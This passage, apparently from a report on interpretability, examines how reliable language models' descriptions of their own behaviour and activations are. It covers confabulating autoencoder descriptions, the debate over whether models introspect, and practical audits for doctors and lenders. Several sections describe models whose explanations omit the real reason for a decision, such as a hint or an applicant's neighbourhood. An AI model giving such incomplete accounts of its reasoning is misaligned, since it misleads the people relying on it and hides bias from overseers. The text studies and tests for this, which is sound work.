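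When a model is trained to describe its own behaviour, its descriptions can be only as reliable as the method that supplied the correct answers for training. Removing a hint and rerunning the model gives a definite result, but feature labels are approximations, and some are wrong. Li and colleagues say that anyone using these descriptions in high-stakes work must always check them with more rigorous methods.

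Developers update models often, so the training may also have to keep up with these updates. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain their earlier behaviour while discouraging changes to that behaviour, though it still changed a little. When the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 63 to 82% of the time, although the models had not been trained on examples of it. Changes to the activations that shifted the model's answer usually shifted its explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89). Without the restraint on behaviour, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

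### Descriptions that invent details

A model can also be trained to describe activations without labels. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes a set of activations in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from the words alone. The first model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

The method rewards useful clues more than true statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four published autoencoders. A reader who saw only the descriptions could pick the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions either had no support in the text the model had been reading or directly contradicted it. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell.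 The description called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Someone who knows the method might infer that the model was processing an unusual real name, but a domain user would probably believe one of the three names.

Activations can contain information that isn't in the text, so a claim the text doesn't support isn't always false. But giving one singer three real names is clearly a mistake. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some kinds of audit.

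Even accurate descriptions may not explain why a model behaved as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave three activation-reading tools to a language model predicting how changes to a prompt would affect another model. None of the tools improved its predictions. Descriptions from one of the tools, an autoencoder, usually mentioned both the relevant detail in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

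### Whether models can introspect

Li's team treats a model's advantage in describing itself as evidence of "privileged access", meaning the model can use information about its own workings that an outsider can't. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model necessarily computes with its own activations, while any other model has to translate them first. The older Llama's success fits this reading well.

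Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state, not just react to that state. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable, but few people would call that introspection.

The researchers also re-examined an experiment in which models had detected tampering with their activations meant to push them towards a concept. They added cases that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Two models that passed the original test often reported tampering in these cases too, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. The researchers conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are incapable of it.

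Other results on privileged access are mixed. The small advantage in the swapped explanations favours it, but Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of it when they trained two models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at judging their own randomness setting than that of other models.

The dispute matters in practice because a model that really monitored its own reasoning might describe it correctly in situations that nobody had trained or tested it on. If its success comes only from familiar activations and good examples, an organisation has to test each kind of question separately. For now, it is safer for a hospital to assume that it needs these separate tests.

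### What a domain user can check

A doctor can check a language model's argument for a diagnosis without knowing whether that argument produced the diagnosis. If the model cites chest pain during exercise, she can look for it in the patient's record and decide whether it supports the diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using self-explanations this way, and suggest that a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also point out that expertise matters, because technical vocabulary may convince a patient to accept an argument that a doctor would recognise as flawed.

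A language model's explanation of its own answer helps a domain user most when she has the important facts in front of her. It does not protect her when it leaves facts out, and experiments with fluent explanations suggest that she may miss errors she would otherwise have caught.

She can also change one detail and ask again. If the explanation gives the patient's age as the deciding factor, she can enter a different age and see whether the answer changes. She should start a new conversation each time, so that the first answer doesn't influence the next. One repeat proves little, because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a model says "heart disease" 70% of the time whatever the age, two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and she could easily conclude that age had made the difference.

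### What still needs technical staff

Karvonen and colleagues automated this check and ran each version of a prompt 30 times. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was explaining a short program, and in 26 of 30 runs it misread the range of random numbers the program could produce. When the investigating software renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one run, so the names had misled the model. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a lender could examine 50 decisions a day for $50 to $100. Technical staff would still have to set up the software, choose which decisions to examine and make sure that each edit changed only one thing.

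They are also the only people likely to notice when explanations leave out a real reason for a decision. Suppose the lender's language model sometimes favours applicants from certain neighbourhoods but always cites income in its explanations. Each explanation looks sensible, and no loan officer sees enough similar cases to notice the pattern. Staff can look for it by changing only the neighbourhood in past applications and comparing the decisions. If the change reverses 2% of decisions, someone who tries 10 applications has an 82% chance (0.98<sup>10</sup>) of seeing no reversals. With 150 applications, the chance of seeing at least one is 95%.

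Staff should keep the model's reasoning as well as its answers, because in more than half of Young's cases only the reasoning mentioned the hint. In the 11.8% of cases where neither mentioned it, staff would have to suspect the hint, remove it and run the model again.
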